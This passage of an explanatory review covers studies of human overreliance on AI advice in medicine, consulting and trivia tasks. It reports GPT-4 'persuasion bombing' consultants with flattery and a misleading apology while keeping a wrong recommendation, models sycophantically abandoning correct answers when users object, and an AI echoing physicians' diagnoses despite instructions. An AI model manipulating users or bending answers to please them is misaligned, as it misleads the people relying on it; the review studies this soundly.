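The third numbered study, with 843 participants, shows where the additional wrong answers came from. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. The shares of wrong answers below are 100% minus the other two figures.

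| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, no AI | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| No payment, with AI | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| Payment, no AI | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| Payment, with AI | 16% | 8% | 76% |

When participants were not paid, the AI added 47 wrong answers per 100 questions. On net, 30 of these replaced "I don't know" and 17 replaced right answers. The 30 are the clearest case of substitution in any of these experiments. The 17 could be substitution or anchoring, because participants did not record their own answers before seeing the AI's.

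Even with payment as motivation, participants who had AI did badly. At 10 cents a question, they would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions. Those without AI would have lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. Payment made people consult the AI less, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and raised their accuracy. But they were still far less willing to say "I don't know" than people who had no AI.

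The participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong, and they got no feedback, so good answers from AI in the past were still a reason to trust it. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, because the AI was usually wrong, its users cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. The experiments show how people behave when a generally useful tool fails without warning, but not whether experts would do the same. A physician usually has some opinion about a case in their own field, but may have none about a legal question or a rare drug interaction.

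### Does deciding first help?

Deciding first should keep users from substituting the AI's answer for their own judgment, and it should make disagreements visible by giving them an answer to compare with the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an early experiment with online crowd workers. They compared ordinary AI advice, given with explanations, to three designs meant to make people think: deciding before seeing the AI's answer, waiting for it, and having to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

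Having to ask for the AI's answer is probably the weakest of the three when the AI is only a click away. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid participants who had to request the answer did so for nearly every question. They said "I don't know" to 2% of the questions, compared with 1% for unpaid participants in a separate experiment where the answer appeared automatically.

Among physicians, the most direct comparison comes from a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some saw the diagnoses of a specially instructed version of GPT-4 before giving their own. The others first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and revised or kept those answers. In both groups, the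 system could summarise where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, those who decided first scored 82%, and those who used only conventional resources scored 75%. The 3-point difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

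This is evidence against assuming that deciding first improves accuracy, but the study didn't test whether it protects people from false advice, because the researchers planted no errors. The AI alone scored 87%, and when an AI is that good, making people more independent of it can easily lower their scores. Even so, among physicians who decided first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI's output and rose in 52.

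The order also changed the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. The AI was instructed to disregard the physician's answers, but it didn't do so consistently. A physician with a wrong diagnosis could therefore receive what looked like independent confirmation. Users can get a more independent second opinion from an LLM by giving it the case without their own answer.

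Newer work also combines deciding first with other prompts to think. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of where to place AI summaries, describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. Some clinicians already recommend deciding first. In an essay for *Time*, Doraiswamy and Benioff advise radiologists to read a scan carefully before using an AI tool. They describe a Duke University test in which a tool for brain scans helped expert radiologists find subtle abnormalities but also raised false alarms. Their advice is plausible, but false alarms alone don't show that the order matters.

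### What deciding first costs

One drawback of deciding before seeing the AI's answer is that it takes longer. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues took an average of 688 seconds per case when they decided first and 631 when the AI went first, a difference that could have been due to chance. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and became statistically significant.

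Users may also dislike the procedure. Participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Nearly all the physicians studied by Everett and colleagues enjoyed using the system in either order, but they had volunteered for a one-hour study of AI. A clinician who has to record a judgment dozens of times a day may feel differently.

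A more serious drawback of deciding first is that people may stick with a wrong answer. The dermatologists who accepted only 10% of the AI's corrections had all decided first, so we can't tell how much of their resistance came from doing so. If deciding first does make people hold on to their answers, they will keep wrong answers as well as right ones.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how good the AI is. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time, and that the expert's errors and the AI's are independent. Suppose also that deciding first raises the share of right answers kept against wrong advice (RSR) from 50% to 80%, but lowers the share of wrong answers corrected by right advice (RAIR) from 70% to 60%. For 1,000 cases, the result would be:

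| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right, AI wrong | 160 | 40 |
| Expert wrong, AI right | 160 | 190 |
| Right answers saved by deciding first | 48 | 12 |
| Corrections lost by deciding first | 16 | 19 |
| Net change in right answers | +32 | −7 |

The same procedure improves average accuracy with the weaker AI and slightly reduces it with the stronger one, although it prevents three fifths of the harmful reversals in both cases. These shares are invented, and no trial has measured both among professionals randomly assigned to the two orders. But such a trade-off could explain why Xu and colleagues found that the order hardly affected final accuracy. An organisation might still accept a small loss of average accuracy if the errors the procedure prevents matter much more than the corrections it loses.

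Deciding before seeing the AI's answer protects only the judgments the user records. Hancock had written out his claims, but not his references, before using GPT-4o.

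## Why explanations and citations can make false answers more convincing

Hancock had another chance to catch the false references, because a citation tells the reader where to look a claim up. The hope is that when an AI system gives reasons and sources with its answers, even a user who never recorded a judgment can notice a bad step in the reasoning, or open the source and find that the claim isn't there. The US Food and Drug Administration has also called on developers of medical AI to make their systems' logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

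A heatmap on an X-ray is an attempt to show what influenced the model. The reasons an LLM writes under its answer, however, support the answer without necessarily reflecting how the model arrived at it, as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out. Either kind of explanation can expose an error only if it looks worse when the answer is false. If a model writes equally good reasons for true and false answers, the reasons just make both more convincing.

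### Dermatology answers with sources attached

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested AI answers with cited sources on 46 physicians in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. The researchers built CORA, which searches clinical guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages. An LLM then answers from those passages and lists the ones it used. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that choice, and kept or changed their own answer.

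The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, it had agreed with the physician's original right answer, so its choice can't explain the change.

The physicians were better at telling right advice from wrong than the dermatologists who rated skin lesions in the study by Küper and colleagues. Their RAIR was 64.3% and their RSR 64.6%. But these averages hide a large difference between cases where a citation seemed to support CORA and cases where none did:

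| | Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | Kept a right answer against CORA's wrong one (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No citation seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

The physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. They almost always resisted wrong answers that had no such citation.

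Apparent support from a citation was a useful cue. In each of the table's 219 cases, either the physician or CORA was right, but not both. CORA was right in 84% of the cases with apparent support and 67% of those without. A physician who switched to CORA's answer whenever a citation seemed to support it, and only then, would have gained 121 right answers and lost 23. But physicians who saw apparent support could hardly tell good advice from bad. They switched to CORA's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong.

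The figure of 34.8% rests on only 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. The interval for unsupported wrong answers starts at 79%, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Its cause is much less certain, because the researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted their own answer may have read the passage generously and then switched, and might have switched without any citation. To test what caused the difference, Chanda and colleagues propose presenting right and wrong answers with supporting evidence, evidence that only matches the topic, contradicting evidence or no evidence.

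The experiment also can't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from the citations, because every physician saw them and none reconsidered their decisions without help. By subtraction, CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had copied it.

In some ways, the conditions favoured careful reading. The physicians had to judge every passage, and the researchers highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines and textbook, so a prestigious title couldn't sway anyone. But users at work may not open the source at all. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study of LLM-based search in which people rarely clicked on the links.

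### Real sources that don't support the claim

A cited source can exist and cover the right subject without supporting the claim in the case at hand. Suppose an LLM recommends doxycycline, an antibiotic, for a pregnant woman with rosacea, and cites a real guideline that recommends the drug for rosacea. The cited passage is about adults in general, and doctors usually avoid doxycycline in pregnancy. Many physicians would catch this mistake because they know about the risk, but they would be less likely to catch one involving an exception they had never learned.

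The way these systems find sources makes such partial matches common. CORA first ranked passages by how close they were in meaning to the question. A passage about the right disease and drug will rank highly whether or not it contains the deciding fact, so seeing them mentioned is poor evidence that the answer is right. A second LLM then judged whether the passages were sufficient and searched again if they weren't. The researchers used only questions that had passed this step, and the physicians still judged about 40% of the cited passages unsupportive.

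An expert can confirm in seconds that a passage mentions the right disease and drug, but to notice an omission, the expert has to work out what the passage should contain. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment on how people read an AI's step-by-step reasoning about moral questions, found that readers detected omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented details. Readers also reported more errors when the AI's verdict was wrong, even if the reasoning contained no errors. Some apparently judged the reasoning by whether they agreed with its conclusion.

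Physicians often disagreed about whether a passage supported CORA's answer, which suggests that the judgment is hard even for specialists. An outdated guideline can fully support an answer that is no longer right, so Chanda and colleagues go a little too far in arguing that no source could truly have supported CORA when it was wrong. Even a perfect reading of such a guideline would not reveal the error.

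Ding and colleagues, whose work Chanda and colleagues discuss, found that non-experts reported more trust in LLM answers with citations, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. The study measured reported trust, so it doesn't show that people would have acted on the answers.

### Heatmaps that showed the wrong thing

An earlier experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether an explanation helps clinicians notice that an AI is using a bad rule. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

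Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so these clinicians could see evidence of a mistake.

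| | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from a baseline of 73.0% without AI. With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (95% confidence interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but they clearly didn't undo the harm.

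Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. If a heatmap highlights a rib, a clinician has to know that the colour marks what influenced the model, and that bone density is no reason to diagnose pneumonia. Even then, the clinician has learned only that the AI's diagnosis is based on irrelevant evidence, and still has to work out what is wrong with the patient. A heatmap over the lungs is even less informative, because the model could be using the right part of the image and still produce the wrong diagnosis.

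Later research has not been much more encouraging. According to Chanda and colleagues, Prinster and colleagues found in 2024 that heatmaps made radiologists defer faster to the AI's diagnoses, whether right or wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost all types of explanation have affected how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily improving their ability to tell right advice from wrong. It cites the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues as a sign that experienced physicians are more resilient than the public, but the experiment is weak evidence of resilience.

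### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations do sometimes reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people choose, not always consciously, between trusting the AI, solving the task themselves and using the explanation to check the answer. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if checking with it takes much less effort than solving the task. If the two take about the same effort, people have little reason to use the explanation, and many will accept the answer without checking it.

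In one experiment, crowd workers had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in 10-by-10 mazes, because people could easily solve them on their own. It reduced overreliance in 50-by-50 mazes, where checking a coloured line for walls is far easier than searching the whole maze. The researchers had also expected an improvement in 25-by-25 mazes, but didn't find a clear one.

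Other participants then received the same path in words, as a long list of steps such as "left, up, right". The list contained all the information needed to catch the error, but participants had to trace each step on the maze. Overreliance was no lower than with no explanation. In a further test with only 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed a wrong suggestion. This shows that people reject advice they can see is wrong, but the colour change isn't a practical design for most tasks, because an AI that could reliably mark its own mistakes could usually avoid making them.

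A maze also has a property that most professional questions lack: the explanation of a wrong answer always contained a visible error. Questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, may come closest among text tasks, because a reader can compare the AI's argument with the question on the page. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations written by an LLM helped participants on these questions both when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

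| What participants saw | Agreed with right AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer with an LLM's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Participants recovered from more wrong answers when they saw explanations. They would have recovered from fewer if the explanations had only been persuasive, so the reasons must have helped some of them think the question through. Still, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

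The account by Vasconcelos and colleagues fits the earlier calculation, in which a two-minute check that found 90% of errors was worthwhile if more than 3.7% of outputs were wrong. If a quoted passage cuts the check to 30 seconds and users still find 90% of errors, checking is worthwhile if more than 0.9% of outputs are wrong.

A citation can lead users to replace a good check with a weak one. If they spend 30 seconds confirming only that the cited passage is on the right topic, they might find 20% of errors. In 1,000 outputs with 100 errors, they would then miss 80, compared with 10 if they did the full check. Because they believe they have checked, they may also be more confident in those 80 errors than if they had never looked.

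### Fluent wording and what people already know

Users may also take good writing as a sign of truth, and GPT-4 made even the consultants' wrong recommendations more persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of such writing on decisions by adding LLM explanations of varying persuasiveness to an AI's predictions. Participants who saw only the predictions relied more on correct predictions than on wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, so accuracy didn't improve. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide, so haste is unlikely to fully explain the increased reliance on wrong predictions.

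Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied a related effect, the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated a fairly small effect of 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for signs of publication bias.

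In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made statements more believable even when participants knew enough to judge them correctly. Researchers had long assumed that knowing the answer prevented this effect. One of the study's false statements, quoted in Pacific Standard's *The Persuasive Power of Repeated Falsehoods*, was that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots. Participants who had read it once were more likely to believe it later. In the second experiment, 39 people judged 176 statements, half of which they were likely to know about, according to *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*.

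Fazio and colleagues compared two models of what happens when someone reads a false statement. In both, K is the chance of retrieving the relevant knowledge, F is the chance of going by fluency, and G is the chance of guessing "true" when neither helps. If people search their knowledge first, the chance that they accept the statement is:

(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

If fluency comes first and people use their knowledge only when they don't go by fluency, the chance is:

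F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose people have a 90% chance of recalling knowledge that contradicts a false claim, and a 50% chance of guessing "true" when they have nothing else to go on. Suppose also that repetition raises their chance of relying on fluency, or how easily they process the claim, from 10% to 30%. If they check their knowledge first and turn to fluency only when they recall nothing relevant, repetition raises acceptance of the claim only from 5.5% to 6.5%. If fluency comes first, acceptance rises from 14.5% to 33.5%. Knowledge still helps in the second case, but only when people don't judge the claim by its fluency.

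Fazio's data favoured the model in which fluency comes first, but more recent work leaves the question open. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, found support for the idea that repetition makes people worse at telling true from false, but could not rule out the other model if people know true facts better than they recognise falsehoods. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports strong evidence that knowledge comes first, from two experiments with 324 participants designed to separate the models. The evidence supports the conclusion that knowing better doesn't always protect people, but not that fluency generally overrides knowledge.

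These experiments differ greatly from a specialist reading an LLM's answer. The participants mostly judged trivia, and the researchers made statements fluent by repeating them, not by writing them well. Schmidt and Heck note that other ways of making statements easier to process, such as higher visual contrast, have had mixed results. A closer parallel would be an LLM that repeats the same false claim throughout a long answer or over several conversations.

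*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that the effect is absent when people focus on accuracy the first time they read a statement. Ye and colleagues likewise suggest that judging whether a statement is true when first seeing it may reduce the effect. A physician who asks whether each sentence of an AI summary is true may therefore be better protected than one who skims it and plans to check later.

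### Displays that help users check

Showing people evidence without a written argument for either side can help them judge it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants decided whether claims were true with an explanation by ChatGPT, with passages retrieved from a reference source, or with no help. When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, those who read it were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% of those with no help and 54% of those with the passages. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they didn't notice the difference. But they did best of all when the explanation was right, so replacing explanations with passages would make people less accurate on those claims. The study had only 16 participants per condition.

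Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment, in which 308 members of the public answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional LLM. The researchers varied whether its answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

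This finding is compatible with the results for CORA because Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without sources, whereas Chanda and colleagues compared sources that seemed supportive with sources that didn't. Sources can expose some errors and hide others. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, the citations seemed unsupportive in 25 of 48 cases, and the physician kept the right answer in 23 of those 25. Physicians mostly gave up right answers in the other 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so their results don't show whether the citations did more to expose errors or to hide them.

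People in the experiment by Kim and colleagues also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The researchers used contradictions that had arisen naturally, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The finding suggests that as AI systems write better and contradict themselves less often, their remaining errors may be harder to see.

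Making evidence quicker to find can make errors harder to catch. *HoT* (2025) tested a method in which an LLM highlights the facts in a question and the parts of its answer that rely on them. People checked highlighted answers about 25% faster and were better at recognising right ones, but worse at recognising wrong ones. The same model produces the answer and the highlights, so it probably won't highlight a fact it overlooked, and readers who follow the highlights may overlook that fact too.

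For systems like CORA, Chanda and colleagues suggest warning users when the search for evidence went badly, showing whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject, and requiring an explicit check before users change their own answer. They have not yet tested these designs. In the rosacea example, a useful warning would be that the cited passage doesn't mention pregnancy.

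## What happens when users challenge a false answer or meet contrary evidence

Users who suspect that an answer is wrong can check it elsewhere, but it's easier to ask the AI. Users who suspect nothing may still discover the error later, from how things turn out or from a correction.

### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Some of the consultants who used GPT-4 to choose a brand for Boston Consulting Group's fictional client questioned its analysis. Walsh writes in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied 72 of them and logged all 4,339 of their prompts.

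When questioned, GPT-4 at first added statistics and other information in support of the original recommendation. If the consultant pressed further, its replies became apologetic and flattering, with promises of more effort and openness, but the recommendation stayed the same. After still more questions, the replies used a wider range of appeals, including claims to credibility, further arguments and attempts to build rapport. One reply included an apology for the confusion, followed by a suggestion that the consultant had not provided any financial data.

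Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing", but they coded what GPT-4 wrote and didn't isolate its effect on the consultants' decisions. In the wider experiment, consultants with GPT-4 chose the right brand less often than those without it, but the group with GPT-4 included people who never questioned its analysis. To measure the effect of arguing with GPT-4, researchers would have to randomly assign some consultants to question it in the chat and others to check its analysis against the interview notes.

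Stackpole (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, reports that the study had 244 consultants. If the 72 were the ones among them who tried to validate GPT-4's output, about 70% never tried.

Downes (2026) objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. The first objection is good, but the second is weaker because most of the consultants working without AI chose the same brand, so the material probably supported that choice.

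### Models that give way

Newer models often have the opposite problem and abandon a right answer because the user objects, which researchers call sycophancy. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested three models by replying "You are wrong!" to both right and wrong answers. The number of corrections for GPT-5.2 below is calculated from its other results.

| | Right before | Right after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
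|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 49 | 93 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 114 | 30 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 166 | 14 | 11 |

When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 71% of its right answers and Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 8%, yet both corrected the same number of mistakes. Milder challenges change fewer answers. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed 4–11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15–34% when given explicit false objections.

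An apology from an AI is a poor guide to whether its answer has changed. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged the answers of 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18% and abandoned it in 15%. A third of the replies contained an apology, and the models kept their claim in 59% of these, compared with 68% of the replies without an apology. A user who reads the apology and skims the rest could easily think that the AI has corrected something.

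About 96% of the initial factual answers in that experiment were correct, so keeping the claim was usually the right response. Another LLM sorted the replies into these categories, and its labels matched a human expert's only 71% of the time, so the shares are rough.

GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of the replies that Alnasser and colleagues collected, but it gave up 23% of its right answers in *Certainty robustness*. The two tests used different questions, challenges and definitions of abandoning an answer, so a user can't assume that a model that kept its answers in one published test will do so in their own conversation.

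### What a change of answer tells the user

Suppose a user challenges an answer without giving a reason, and the AI changes it. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, provides the numbers needed to work out how likely the new answer is to be right. Lee gave small open models multiple-choice questions, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let them write a reply before answering again. One of them, Qwen3-4B, was right 66% of the time at first. After the challenge, it changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones and 43.2% of its wrong answers to right ones. For 1,000 questions, that gives:

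| | Right at first | Wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the challenge | 570 | 147 |
| Wrong after the challenge | 90 | 193 |

If the model changes its answer, the new one is right at most 62% of the time (147 of at least 237 changes). If it keeps its answer, that answer is right at least 75% of the time (570 of at most 763). The exact percentages are unknown because some of the 193 answers that were wrong both before and after the challenge may have changed from one wrong answer to another. Whether the model changes its answer therefore tells the user something, but not nearly enough to settle who is right.

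Challenging every answer still raised this model's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. Lee shows that a challenge helps on average when:

accuracy before the challenge < correction rate / (correction rate + rate of abandoning right answers)

For Qwen3-4B, the limit is 43.2 / (43.2 + 13.6), or 76%. An AI that was right 95% of the time and changed its answers at the same rates would be well above it. If challenged on 1,000 questions, it would abandon 129 right answers and correct only 22 wrong ones, so a changed answer would be right at most 14% of the time. When a very accurate AI changes its answer after a bare objection, the user should probably go back to the first answer. This assumes the user challenges answers at random. An expert who objects mainly to wrong answers would do better.

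The model also needs a long enough reply to reason in. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens (words or parts of words), Qwen3-4B corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and challenging it no longer raised its accuracy.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) used open questions with short answers and found that objecting without offering an alternative unsettled right answers but rarely fixed wrong ones. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, made 81 errors that it repeated when asked again. Asking several more times fixed two of them, and starting a new conversation fixed none. Giving it the right answer fixed 75–95%, depending on the wording. But when Tran suggested a plausible wrong answer, models often adopted that too. Lee's models probably corrected themselves more often because they could reason at length and had only four options to choose from.

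Users therefore get the most reliable corrections when they already know the answer. Starting a new conversation keeps a user's objection from influencing the AI, but the AI can still repeat its mistake.

Training a model to keep its answer when challenged doesn't necessarily solve this. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested more recent models on questions paired with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer. Half of the claims were right. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the claims when they came from the user and 98% when they came from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%, respectively.

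A model that always recognised the right answer would have adopted 50% of the claims in both cases. Sonnet 5 must have accepted nearly every false claim attributed to a trustworthy source, while Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the true ones. Instructions meant to make models less sycophantic also made them less willing to accept claims from trustworthy sources. So a model that resists a user's mistaken objection may also resist a correct one.

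The influence of trustworthy sources on models is a particular risk for professionals, who often cite guidelines and textbooks from memory. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's report of what a lookup tool had returned influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's own output. A physician who objects to an answer by citing a misremembered guideline could likewise get the model to agree.

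Users may also prefer models that give in to pressure. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an AI told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time under pressure, compared with 59.6% without that instruction. Users rated the more accurate version as less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy.

Randazzo and colleagues recommend several measures, including checking facts outside the chat and having a second AI criticise the output. Checking outside the chat is good advice whether the model tends to defend its answers or abandon them when challenged.

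### Physicians who saw the outcomes

Physicians can fail to learn from patient outcomes, even though outcomes are evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's reply. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience to imagine treating a fictitious rare disease with a fictitious drug still in development. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

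The labels were false, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Yet the physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both, the difference between the two recovery rates.

Following the labels made them look right. At these treatment rates, an average physician would see roughly the following:

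| AI's label | Treated | Recovered with drug | Untreated | Recovered without drug | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19.4 of 30 |
| Low sensitivity | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 of 30 |

Patients labelled highly sensitive recovered more often than the others (65% against 48%), but only because more of them got the drug. To see that the labels were false, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups. A physician who followed the labels completely, treating everyone labelled highly sensitive and no one else, could not have made this comparison. They would have seen recovery rates of 70% and 20%, which accurate labels might also have produced.

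Most physicians treated enough patients in both groups to have some evidence against the labels, though each physician's evidence was noisy. In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians treated 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both.

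The physicians did not treat about 19 of the 30 patients labelled as having low sensitivity, and about 13 of those 19 would have recovered anyway, so a shortage of untreated patients can't explain the rating of 47.2. In both experiments, the rating for the highly sensitive group was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have judged the drug by that figure and paid little attention to patients who recovered without it.

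People can make this mistake without AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in experiments that did not explicitly describe the labels as AI-based. Neither experiment with physicians included a group that saw no labels or a group that saw labels from a human, so the results don't show how much the AI mattered. The physicians' attitudes to AI and their ratings of this AI's reliability did not predict how they treated patients.

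It was also reasonable for the physicians to follow the labels at first, because they had no other information about the patients and no particular reason to think the AI was unreliable. But they had seen 60 outcomes by the time they gave their ratings, and they should have relied more on that evidence.

Testing a label properly requires giving some patients a different treatment from the one it indicates, which an individual physician often can't justify. A hospital could instead compare patients who had different labels but received the same treatment. It would have to account for other differences between them, because physicians don't choose treatments at random.

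### Errors that outlast the AI

People can also keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, taught people a simple rule for diagnosing a fictitious disease, based on whether an image had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI diagnosed the images correctly except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong.

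In one experiment, 199 people recruited online first classified images either with an AI or alone, and then all worked alone. In the first phase, people with the AI got 35% of the 40/60 images wrong, compared with 6% for those without it. In the second phase, people who had used the AI got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the others.

A further experiment tested whether working alone first would protect people. It didn't:

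| Order | Wrong on 40/60 images in first phase | Wrong on 40/60 images in second phase |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

The people who first worked alone showed they could do the task, but they made many more errors once they had the AI's advice. About 81% of all participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, so knowing that an AI is sometimes wrong is evidently not enough to protect people from its errors.

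The errors that remained after the AI was gone may have occurred because people had learned its false rule, or because they needed time to start looking carefully again. Some images in the unassisted phase had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule could not classify them. People who had just used the AI classified more of these images in the direction of its error, which favours the first explanation.

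Vicente and Matute have since found that warnings about AI error can reduce this carry-over. But in their 2026 paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who had received AI support still made more errors than those who had worked alone throughout, even with a warning.

These participants were students and online volunteers who had learned the rule minutes earlier. A specialist with years of practice may be less easily influenced. But Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

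### When a correction arrives

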